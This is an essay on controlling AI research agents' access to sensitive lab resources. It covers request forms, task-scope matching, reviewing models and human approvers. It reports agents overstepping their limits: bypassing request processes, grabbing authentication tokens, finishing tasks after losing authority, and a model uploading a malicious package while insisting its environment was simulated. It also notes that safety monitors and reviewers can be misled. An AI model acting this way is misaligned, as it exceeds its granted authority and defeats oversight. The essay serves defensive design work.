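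Claude completed only 19.9% of tasks without help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as not completing the task in the experiment, but a laboratory might prefer it, since a person can restart a stopped agent. For Claude and GPT-5.2, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction with labels (30.0% and 68.9%). A laboratory should therefore test both approaches on its own model before adopting either.

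Real cost labels would probably work less well than those in the experiment, which separated ordinary from stronger tools perfectly in every task. The tools were also simulated, and each condition ran only once. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still kept most of the benefit. A model may also follow a wrong label, so the labels have to come from a source that an attacker cannot edit.

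### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a fuller scheme in which access has a running price that the agent can see. An agent starts with a small baseline, and its owner limits what it may acquire without a change of policy. The organisation's security team also forbids dangerous combinations, which might include reading untrusted text, holding private data and sending information outside in the same session. An agent that has read private data counts as holding it until the session ends, even if its right to read the data has expired.

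Within these limits, each grant costs a certain amount per minute. The total rate is

ρ = *s* × Σ *h*·*w*

where the sum runs over all the grants an agent currently holds. The weight *w* measures the power of a grant, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. With none of the three elements above it is 1, with one it is 1.5 and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third element at any price. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time, which makes a burst of requests expensive.

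The agent's extra rights draw on a budget that refills steadily. If the budget runs out, the credential broker, which issues the temporary credentials, withdraws all rights above the baseline. If a request needs more than the remaining budget, it goes to the owner. The agent can also see how much of the budget its unused rights are taking up, and can stop this by giving them back early.

In the worked example, an agent has to repair a program in a public repository. Its baseline already includes untrusted text, so the charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a way to send information out, which raises *s* to 3, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for 6 minutes to find the fault, then requests write access. Because this is its second request, the combined rate is 14 instead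 of 12. It returns both rights after another 6 minutes. The total charge is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had taken both rights for 20 minutes at the start.

The budget also firmly limits exposure. In the example, it holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute, so over eight hours an agent can spend at most 600 + 5 × 480 = 3,000 units unless the owner adds more. At the lowest price, that buys at most 50 hours of read access to single resources. The limit holds even if the agent ignores prices, provided it has no other way to get access.

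Almost all of this is still a proposal. The worked example comes from a short simulation with illustrative numbers and no real agent. The labelling experiment tested one element, a visible cost, but its costs were fixed numbers that did not change with the rights the agent already held. Nobody charged the agent or took rights away. It is still unknown whether agents return rights early to save budget, or whether a budget tight enough to matter would stop legitimate work.

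A laboratory could adopt the owner's limit, the forbidden combinations and early release now, because they do not depend on getting the prices right. I would wait to adopt pricing until someone has tested it with real agents.

### Agents that act without asking

ToolPrivBench measures choices among tools that an agent already has, but agents have also bypassed the request process. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests for employees. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had told it to. Vuppala does not name the model or say how often this happened, so the case shows only that a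 little urgency can be enough to make an agent bypass the process.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. The model sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission, and during an internal pilot it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give software access to other systems. Anthropic found that better prompting fixed some of the excess initiative in coding work, and it changed its coding product accordingly. Prompting did not reduce the problem when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic considers the aim of completing assigned tasks a good explanation for this behaviour, and it found no sign of a hidden goal.

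That explanation is reassuring about the model's motives but less so about its access. Any token an agent can find and use is part of its baseline access, regardless of the written policy. The laboratory has to remove stray credentials from the agent's environment, and its systems have to reject calls the agent has no right to make. Vuppala's design does this by having a separate service change permissions, using a credential the assistant never sees.

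Blocking the other routes also causes problems if the agent doesn't know about the limits. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 tasks. The strictest setting blocked most internet access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents learned of these limits only through ordinary error messages. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the limits, which may account for part of the drop in success. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or gave a wrong answer, and few agents stopped early. An agent that knew its limits and could ask for more rights might have avoided some of this waste, though the experiment did not test that.

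### Handling one request in the example project

Suppose one of the twenty agents studying why the unreleased model cheats has collected coding tests on which the model cheats and similar ones on which it doesn't. To compare the model's activations on the two sets, the agent has to request the 2-hour grant on one checkpoint, because its baseline rights don't include reading activations.

The instructions an agent starts with should list the rights it holds, those it may request and those it can never have. They should also explain how to submit a request and how long an answer usually takes, and tell the agent to retry after a temporary error before requesting stronger rights. A tool for checking its current rights is also useful, because instructions can go out of date during a long task. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents in 36 runs where ownership changed during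 the task and the agent no longer had authority to finish. A GPT model finished anyway in 25 runs, but in only 2 when it had a tool for checking its status.

An agent's instructions should not contradict limits set elsewhere in the system. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out, and all of them stopped. When their instructions also claimed that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o stopped in only 20% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time. For the activation request, a general line such as "you have full permission to investigate this model" could have a similar effect, so it is safer to name the permitted operations.

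Designers disagree about how much a refusal should reveal when an agent asks for more than it is allowed, such as three checkpoints when the project allows one. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, tells the agent which access was denied so that it can ask for the missing permission or find a way to work without the resource. *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic error, because a model that learns why a command failed can rephrase it or probe for what the rule allows.

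Both concerns are reasonable, but a generic error looks much like the temporary failures that led agents to use stronger tools in ToolPrivBench. The refusal should therefore state any limit already in the agent's instructions, without revealing the rules for detecting misuse. Here it could read: "Refused. This project allows one checkpoint per request. You may request one checkpoint for up to 2 hours." The agent learns nothing new about the defences and can correct its request immediately.

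After it resubmits, the agent can keep doing work that its baseline rights allow. It can write the analysis code, test it on made-up numbers of the right size and use ordinary model calls to check that its examples are sound. It may check the status of the request, narrow it or withdraw it. If the connection drops, sending the same request again should return the original tracking number, as Biometric Update recommends, so that the agent doesn't get several grants for one need. If the usual approver is away, the agent may use a backup approver the laboratory named in advance. It may not look for another credential or ask an agent that already has the grant to read the activations for it.

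If an agent runs out of useful work while waiting for access, it should save its progress, report what it is waiting for and stop. The laboratory should treat this as an acceptable result when it scores or trains its agents, because an agent that loses credit for every unfinished task has a reason to seek access another way. If the request is approved, the agent should return the right as soon as the analysis is finished. Twenty 2-hour grants add up to 40 agent-hours of exposure if they run in full, but 30 if every agent returns the right after 90 minutes.

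## Stating a reason and checking it

The agent in the example now has a request that fits the project's limits: one checkpoint, for up to 2 hours. An approver still has to decide whether the agent needs that access. An agent's fluent prose is weak evidence of need, so the request should consist of specific claims that the approver can look up.

### What a request should contain

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that ordinary language alone is a poor way to set an agent's permissions, because people give mistaken instructions, attackers inject their own, and auditors struggle to check the instructions. It proposes translating instructions into a structured form that software can read and that lists permitted actions separately from permitted resources.

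An access request can follow the same pattern with seven fields. The table shows a good and a poor request for the checkpoint. The details are invented, like the rest of the project.

| Field | Good request | Poor request |
|---|---|---|
| Task | CHEAT-14, "Find out why the model edits coding tests", step 3 of the plan | Cheating investigation |
| Resource | Checkpoint 48,000 of the unreleased model | The unreleased model's checkpoints |
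| Operation | Run 600 listed tests and read activations with version 9f2c of the analysis script | Full read access |
| Duration | 90 minutes; a rehearsal on made-up numbers took 70 | 2 hours, or longer if needed |
| Reason | The model edited 212 of the 300 tests in set A and 3 of the 300 in set B. The activations may show what differs before it starts editing. | This access is essential to important safety research, and the researcher is aware of it. |
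| Narrower option tried | Asked the model in text whether each task was a test; its answers were the same for both sets (runs 881 to 884) | All less invasive methods have been exhausted |
| Expected output | One accuracy score per layer and a summary table, under 5 megabytes | Insights into the model's behaviour |

An approver can check most of the good request. The assignment record shows whether this agent is working on CHEAT-14 and whether the plan has a step 3. The project's settings list the checkpoints it may use. The script's version number identifies the exact code, so a reviewer can confirm that the script doesn't change the checkpoint or export raw activations. The model service keeps its own log of runs 881 to 884 and of the runs in which the model edited 212 tests in one set and 3 in the other.

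The protected environment can enforce the 5-megabyte limit on output. Raw activations take up about 1.3 gigabytes per 1,000-token test, or almost 800 gigabytes for all 600 tests, so the limit allows only a tiny part of them to be exported. The approver cannot look up whether the comparison will explain the cheating. That is a research judgement, which needs someone who understands the project.

In the poor request, the approver can confirm that a cheating investigation exists and that the agent belongs to it. The request for several checkpoints exceeds the project's limit, so a simple rule is enough to refuse it. The approver could ask the researcher whether she knows about the request, but a good form is meant to save her that time. The approver has no way to check the words "essential" and "exhausted". The agent may have the same need as the one that wrote the good request, so the refusal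 should name the missing details and let it try again.

An agent that passes work to sub-agents should fill in a separate form for each one. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a case in which a main agent had to judge a disputed boundary change, using one sub-agent to read satellite images, another to check survey measurements and a third to read the legal definition. After training, the main agent gave each sub-agent only the tools and folders its part required, and the team still completed the task. A single illustrative case doesn't show how often such narrow permissions leave out something a sub-agent needs.

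### What a reason is for

A stated reason can help the approver decide, make the requester think before asking, and leave a record to compare later with what the requester did. These uses do not all work equally well when an agent writes the reason.

An approver can't rely much on an agent's reason by itself, as they could on an engineer's. The reason helps them decide only to the extent that it includes facts they can check, such as the run numbers in the good request.

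Making people think about a request works partly because it is a nuisance. A hospital's break-glass screen typically warns a doctor that she has no right to open a record, then lets her in if she gives a reason, which she may have to justify later. A doctor who is only curious may well give up at that point. An agent can write a reason in seconds and has no job to lose, so it faces little of the same effort or threat. The field for narrower options could still help, because the agent must have tried one to answer honestly.

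A stated reason's use as a record carries over best to AI agents, and in one respect it improves. Because the laboratory can log every command an agent runs, software can compare everything the agent did under the grant with what it requested. If the agent asked to run 600 tests and ran 4,000, the difference is obvious whatever reason it gave. This works only when the request is specific, because anything an agent reads would fit a request for "full read access".

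### What hospitals learned from asking for reasons

Many hospitals have long let staff override the normal access limits if they give a reason on the spot. Doctors often need records that nobody could have assigned to them in advance, and a wrong refusal can harm a patient. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on such overrides.

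Staff there started with a basic set of rights and could extend them when necessary. In one month, they did so more than 295,000 times. About 43% of the 12,258 users extended their rights at least once, and these extensions opened the records of about 54% of the system's 99,352 patients. Spending one minute checking each extension would take about 4,900 hours, or roughly 30 people working full time for that month.

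Rostad and Edsberg concluded that these uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse, because it was so large and many reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access to health records, calls for a documented justification and follow-up each time staff grant themselves access. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated a large hospital and found that checking even a few percent of such entries would be a very large job.

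The informative reasons still gave Rostad and Edsberg starting points for redesigning ordinary access so that staff would need fewer overrides. A laboratory could use its agents' requests in the same way. If nearly every agent on a project asks for the same harmless log files, those files belong in the baseline. The laboratory might also build a narrow service for the most common analysis of activations if nearly all the agents ask for them.

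Uninformative reasons would probably be harder to spot from agents than from hospital staff. A hurried nurse types "patient care" or picks the first item on the list, which a reviewer can recognise as empty. An agent would write a different, fluent paragraph each time, which might contain no more information. Requiring longer reasons would make the log slower to read without making it more useful.

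In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre looked for reasons for access in a hospital's other records instead of relying on staff to give them. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. They tested the idea on an access log from the University of Michigan Health System, using software to find common patterns like this and to identify groups of staff who worked together. They could explain more than 94% of the accesses.

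Such an explanation shows that an access fits ordinary work, not that it was proper. Dr Dave could have an appointment with Alice and still read parts of her file out of curiosity. Many accesses can also remain unexplained. If 6% of the Norwegian overrides had no explanation, reviewers would still have about 17,700 cases a month to examine. But they would know where to start, and they would not have to trust what the person under review typed.

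Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), similarly concludes that access should follow the process of care, and suggests using information hospitals already hold about that process. A laboratory has equivalent information in its assignments, experiment plans, job logs and code reviews. These records show why an agent has access, as an appointment shows why a doctor has access, provided that the agent did not write them.

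### Matching a request to the assigned task

Software can do some of this comparison before granting access. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, describe a weakness in ordinary authorisation systems, where the server that issues permissions receives the agent's request but not the task the user assigned. An agent asked to list a company's search services could also request a list of all its cloud subscriptions, and the server would grant the request if its fixed rules allowed the agent to have both.

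In one design, a trusted program between the user and the agent records the user's original words and sends them to the server with the agent's later request. A language model on the server then judges whether the requested tool suits the task. The agent cannot improve its chances of approval by describing the task differently, because the server already has the user's words.

El Helou and colleagues tested two ways of matching tools to tasks. The first had a language model describe the ideal tool for a task, then found the available tool with the most similar description. This method refused 45% of the tools that tasks needed, even when each task needed only one. The second gave GPT-4o the task and the requested tool and asked whether the tool was appropriate, which worked much better.

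The researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 real tool servers with 352 tools in total. GPT-4o wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools, without naming the tools directly. The researchers then simulated correct and incorrect requests for tools. Most of the incorrect requests were for other tools on the same server, and the rest were for tools on unrelated servers. They also used Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks tend to spell out each step.

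The table gives GPT-4o's error rates for individual tools. The refusal rates come directly from the published results. The approval rates are calculated from the reported precision, assuming that correct and incorrect requests were equally common, which fits the published accuracy figures.

| Tools the task needs | Needed tools refused, ASTRA | Needed tools refused, Toucan | Unneeded tools approved, ASTRA | Unneeded tools approved, Toucan |
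|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 12% | 10% | 23% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% | 13% | 22% |

The matcher works well for simple tasks with simple tools, but much less well when the task only implies what it needs. Errors also add up when a task needs several tools. If the matcher approves each needed tool 57% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that needs three tools will lack at least one in about 81% of tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a similar false-negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks.

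Research assignments resemble ASTRA's tasks more than Toucan's. "Find out why the model edits coding tests" does not mention activations, checkpoints or transcripts, although the agents need all of them. A matcher that refused over 40% of necessary tools would stop most of the project, and it would still approve some unnecessary requests. The simulated mistakes were also random choices, whereas a misled agent might pick a tool that sounds relevant. A newer model than GPT-4o may well do better, but a laboratory would have to measure that on its own tasks.

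A matcher also needs a safe default for when it can't reach an answer. The checker in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark on whether groups of agents stay within their authority, compares the specific values in a call with the authorised scope. If the checking model gives no answer, the system records the result as uncertain and does not treat it as permission. A laboratory could send uncertain results to a person.

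### Deriving the permitted operation from the task

An agent can do the wrong thing with a tool that suits its task. Permission to transfer money suits the task "send Bob $100", but it also allows the agent to send Bob $10,000 or send $100 to someone else. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which includes the amount and the recipient. Its method, PAuth, works out the permitted operations from the user's task.

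Suppose the user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." She signs this text so the agent cannot alter it, and each bank's server receives a copy. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program in a very restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that leads to the transfer. Chase then expects a payment to the user's Citi card of one quarter of the balance Citi reports, if that balance exceeds $1,000.

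Chase also needs to verify the balance without relying on the agent's word. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it with a digital signature and a description of how it produced the number. Chase checks the signature and, if the balance is $1,200, calculates $300 and accepts a payment of that amount to the right card. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to send $300 to another account, Chase asks the user for explicit approval.

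Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from these tasks by changing a value, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth allowed all the legitimate work and stopped all 634 calls. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the kind of task.

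The perfect score applies to tasks the researchers had rewritten to state every necessary detail. With the original wording, PAuth authorised 71 of the 100 tasks without further approval. The other 29 left something out or referred to information elsewhere, such as a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". The method also depends on the server's model translating the task correctly. GPT-4.1 did so throughout the test, as did three other models on the parts they were given, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were favourable.

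For the example project, PAuth would suit an instruction such as "Run the 600 tests in list 12 on checkpoint 48,000 and return one accuracy score per layer." A server could derive the checkpoint, the tests and the form of the output from the instruction, and block a call for checkpoint 52,000. The server could do almost nothing with the instruction "Find out why the model edits coding tests", because no specific operation follows from it.

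Even a precise instruction to run an analysis script doesn't show whether the call is safe, because that depends on the code in the script. A bank transfer, by contrast, is fully described by its amount, sender and recipient. For a script, the server would also have to fix the version of the code, and someone would have to review that version.

Task-based checks can also miss repetition. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports an early trial in which an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The fixed scope allowed this because it covered the payment's type and details but not how many times the agent could make it. A request for activations that is reasonable once can be suspicious the fifth time, so the checker should see which grants the project has already received.

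Requests are hardest to decide when the need for access emerges during the research. Suppose the comparison of activations suggests that the cheating began at a particular point in training. The agent then has a good scientific reason to examine an earlier checkpoint that the assignment didn't mention. El Helou's matcher might refuse the request, and PAuth would not derive the right to access that checkpoint. Neither method uses the agent's stated reason, which would provide useful information in this case.

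PAuth's remedy for vague tasks can be adapted to this. In PAuth, the agent may rewrite the task with the missing details filled in and highlighted, and the user confirms the new version before it reaches the servers. In a laboratory, the agent would propose adding a step to the experiment plan and include the result that prompted it. The researcher would accept or reject the step, and the software would check later requests against the amended plan. This still takes the researcher's time, but she is well placed to judge whether the experiment is worth doing.

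### When the agent's own reason misleads it

An agent can give a wrong reason without trying to deceive anyone. The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that the internet it could reach was simulated.

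In its August post, Anthropic called this motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted new evidence in whatever way let them keep their original belief. Anthropic later tested this explanation in several ways in a much fuller assessment, where it used the term "biased reasoning".

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read its evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for an unreleased research model in another run. That model treated 31% of the evidence as real while deciding whether the internet was simulated, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone.

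Changing the model's beliefs did not reliably change its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 decided on the upload, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to about 88%, but the model acted outside the test about as often as before. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model wrote that it would not act against a real target. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

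These results cast doubt on the idea that giving a reason makes an agent reconsider. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The research model was more open to correction. When asked whether it had been biased, it conceded at least partly every time, and it changed its conclusion 28% of the time.

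It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its own reasons. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but its answers contradicted each other, and tools for reading its internal activity gave weak signs of doubts it had not expressed. An approver cannot tell from a request form whether an agent believes its reason, and does not need to, because a false premise leads to the same bad grant either way.

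A second model that reads the agent's account of its own situation before approving access could be misled by that account. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on transcripts of the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

External facts worked better than argument. In one set of replays, the connection returned a plain message that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route after that, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An hour-old approval is therefore unlikely to keep an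 agent within the approved scope, so the system has to check each call.

It also helped when Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid justification. When its original target had gone offline, the model then ended the task within four turns every time. A request form could include the same option, so that an agent could give a reason for stopping.

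None of these runs involved a request for access. The models were performing simulated attacks without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also reports less biased reasoning in its newer models. But in a long research project, too, the goal may be impossible and the agent may grow more committed to one explanation. After 30 hours spent on the theory that the model recognises tests, an agent might read a failed comparison as proof that the pattern lies in an earlier checkpoint. Its written reason might look the same whether this was a good hypothesis or a refusal to give up.

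### Tying the request to facts the agent does not control

The approver should get details of the task, the resource and any earlier attempts from systems the agent cannot edit. The agent can supply a task number, but the approver should read the assignment from the researcher's own entry. If an agent calls a checkpoint "a harmless test copy", the approver should check what it is in the laboratory's inventory. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope, because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was significantly less likely to proceed. An inventory of permitted targets would have shown that the attack was unauthorised, without relying on the model to look for evidence.

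Laboratories can also introduce false premises, as in these incidents, where the models' prompts contained a false statement about internet access. Anthropic now recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the environment is faulty. Before granting access, the approver's system should test whether the environment is isolated instead of copying that claim from the agent or the prompt.

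The laboratory can turn the agent's stated operation and expected output into limits. If it approves version 9f2c of a script, only that version should be able to run, and if the agent states an output of 5 megabytes, that should be the maximum. The agent then gains nothing by understating its plans, because it would receive too little access to carry them out. The stated duration can also become a limit, and the laboratory can compare it with the rehearsal time to check whether 90 minutes is reasonable.

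Evidence that a narrower option failed is somewhat weaker. A service log can prove that the agent made 600 ordinary model calls and received certain answers, but not that its questions were sensible. An agent could choose a weak test to get the larger right. For an expensive or sensitive grant, a separate copy of the model could review the questions and raw answers without seeing the agent's explanation, much as Anthropic's separate copies judged the evidence from the incidents.

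This leaves the scientific argument in free text. It should stay on the form because it helps the researcher see why an unexpected request might be worthwhile and may later show where the baseline is too narrow. But the argument should not make up for a failed check elsewhere. If it depends on a result, the agent should link to the logged result. If it depends on a new direction for the project, the researcher should add that direction to the plan before the agent receives the extra right.

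## Deciding which requests a rule, a model or a person approves

Once software has checked the facts in a request, an approver has to allow or refuse it. Applying a fixed rule is immediate and consistent, but doesn't assess what the access is for. A reviewing model can compare the request with the task, though it may make the same mistakes as the agent. A person can decide whether an experiment is worth the risk, but human review is slow and a laboratory has few people to do it. Most laboratories will need all three, so they have to decide which requests go to each.

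### Rules and reviewing models

In the example project, a rule can compare the requested checkpoint with the project's list and the requested time with the 2-hour limit. But it would also approve a pointless experiment that stayed within those limits. Rules can also easily become too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets a coding agent run almost any program.

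Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that combines rules with a model. Fixed rules let the agent read files, search and edit within the project folder. Most other actions go to a reviewing model, which first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

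The full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored both the explanations and the tool output, the reviewer did worse on the 52 cases. A laboratory can apply this to access requests by giving the model the structured fields and the laboratory's own records, and showing the agent's free-text argument only to the researcher.

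OpenAI's coding product, Codex, also sends requests to a separate reviewing agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. That approval rate may be reasonable if nearly every request is routine, so it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping. OpenAI calls the arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewer replaces the person without expanding what the agent may do without approval.

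Trębacz and colleagues separate the agent's role from the reviewer's because an agent trained to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, while a reviewer with a narrower job has less reason to do so. But separate roles do not correct a misunderstanding that both models share, and neither company's account measures how often that happens. A reviewer from another developer might make different mistakes, although using one could mean sending confidential requests outside the laboratory. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers sometimes misled their reviewer, and that the reviewer does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions.

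Models differ greatly in how reliably they take authorisation into account when reviewing requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether a reviewing model changes its verdict when only the authorisation for an operation changes. Out of 24 linked pairs of cases, the three models tested judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 pairs. A laboratory should run a test like this before it relies on a particular model as a reviewer.

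### How well people judge requests

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a simulated personal assistant asked 205 people for permission to use their data. In a quarter of the questions, it also asked for data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they realised it wasn't. They also made the opposite mistake with sensitive data, withholding Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required one.

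These participants were members of the public deciding about their own data, and laboratory staff would know more. But the gap between 78% and 38% suggests that much depends on whether the approver can tell what a task needs. A security officer who doesn't understand activation research would be in a similar position to the participants who relied on what the assistant told them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven. For a second group, a model handled routine actions, which cut the number of decisions from 18 to 10. The model referred all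 seven improper actions to the person, but people still approved 46% of them, so there was no sign that having fewer decisions to make improved their judgment.

A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the improper actions came back to them for a decision, they approved 67% of them. Rules reduce people's work only if they settle requests, so a laboratory should not default to "ask a person" whenever it is unsure.

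The largest comparison of people with a model comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. A person who rarely approves access and is responsible for the model weights would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

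The same results show that a second check can add little. The model missed 116 commands, and people blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the model's mistakes and people's mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16. The commands the model missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

Experienced reviewers make mistakes too. In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic reported that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic gives no error rate, but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. People who approve access requests should likewise have to record which fact shows that a warning is wrong before they override it.

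Approval fatigue makes human review less reliable. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. When the system sent that reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

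### Routing requests by resource, operation and duration

The table gives a reasonable starting point for the example project, though its durations are illustrative. Every request first goes through the checks on its task, resource and limits, and a rule refuses any that fail.

| Resource | Operation | Duration | Approver | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster | Run a large job within the project's budget | Up to 3 hours | Rule | A rule always answers |
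| Shared cluster | Run a job that exceeds the budget or the 3 hours | As requested | One person from the cluster team | Wait one working day, then refuse |
| De-identified transcripts | Read the project's fixed 500 | Up to 30 minutes | Model | Send to the privacy team |
| De-identified transcripts | Read any others | Up to 30 minutes | Model, then one person from the privacy team | Wait one working day, then refuse |
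| Unreleased model | Fine-tune through the service | Up to 8 hours | Model, then one person outside the project | Wait one working day, then refuse |
| One checkpoint | Read activations with a new script | Up to 2 hours | Model, then two people | Wait one working day, then refuse |
| One checkpoint | Read activations with a script two people have approved for it | Up to 2 hours | Rule | A rule always answers |
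| One checkpoint | Read activations | Over 2 hours | Rule refuses | A rule always answers |
| Weights file | Copy | Any | Rule refuses | A rule always answers |

The transcript request takes the shorter route. A rule confirms that the agent is working on the cheating investigation and has requested the project's usual 500 transcripts for no more than 30 minutes. The reviewing model then checks whether the current step of the experiment plan requires the text itself. It approves the request if that step is to compare how users phrase their requests, but refuses and directs the agent to the counting service if the step is only to measure how often the unreleased model edits a test.

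The activation request takes longer. After it passes the rule's checks, the reviewing model reads the analysis script and the log of the agent's earlier attempt with ordinary model calls. The researcher then decides whether the comparison is worth making, and a member of the weight-security team decides whether the script is safe to run.

If another agent on the project wants to run the same script on the same checkpoint with the same output limit, a rule can approve the request, because the two people have already judged everything that matters about it. If all twenty agents used this script, the laboratory would need two human decisions instead of forty. The approval should end with the project, and it should cover a fixed number of runs because small outputs add up. If the script changes at all, both people must review it again.

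### Who should sign

The researcher understands the experiment best, but she wants its result. A refusal would delay her work, while a leaked model would harm the whole laboratory. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an AI system should not benefit from approving its output. The researcher should therefore confirm that the project needs the access, and someone outside the project should decide whether to grant it.

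Two people should approve a request when a mistaken approval could cause serious and permanent harm. New code that runs next to the weights needs two approvals because it might extract the weights, which nobody could undo. A large cluster job needs only one, since the cluster team can stop it. A second approval is most useful when the two people know different things, as a researcher and a security specialist do. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second person may assume that the first has checked.

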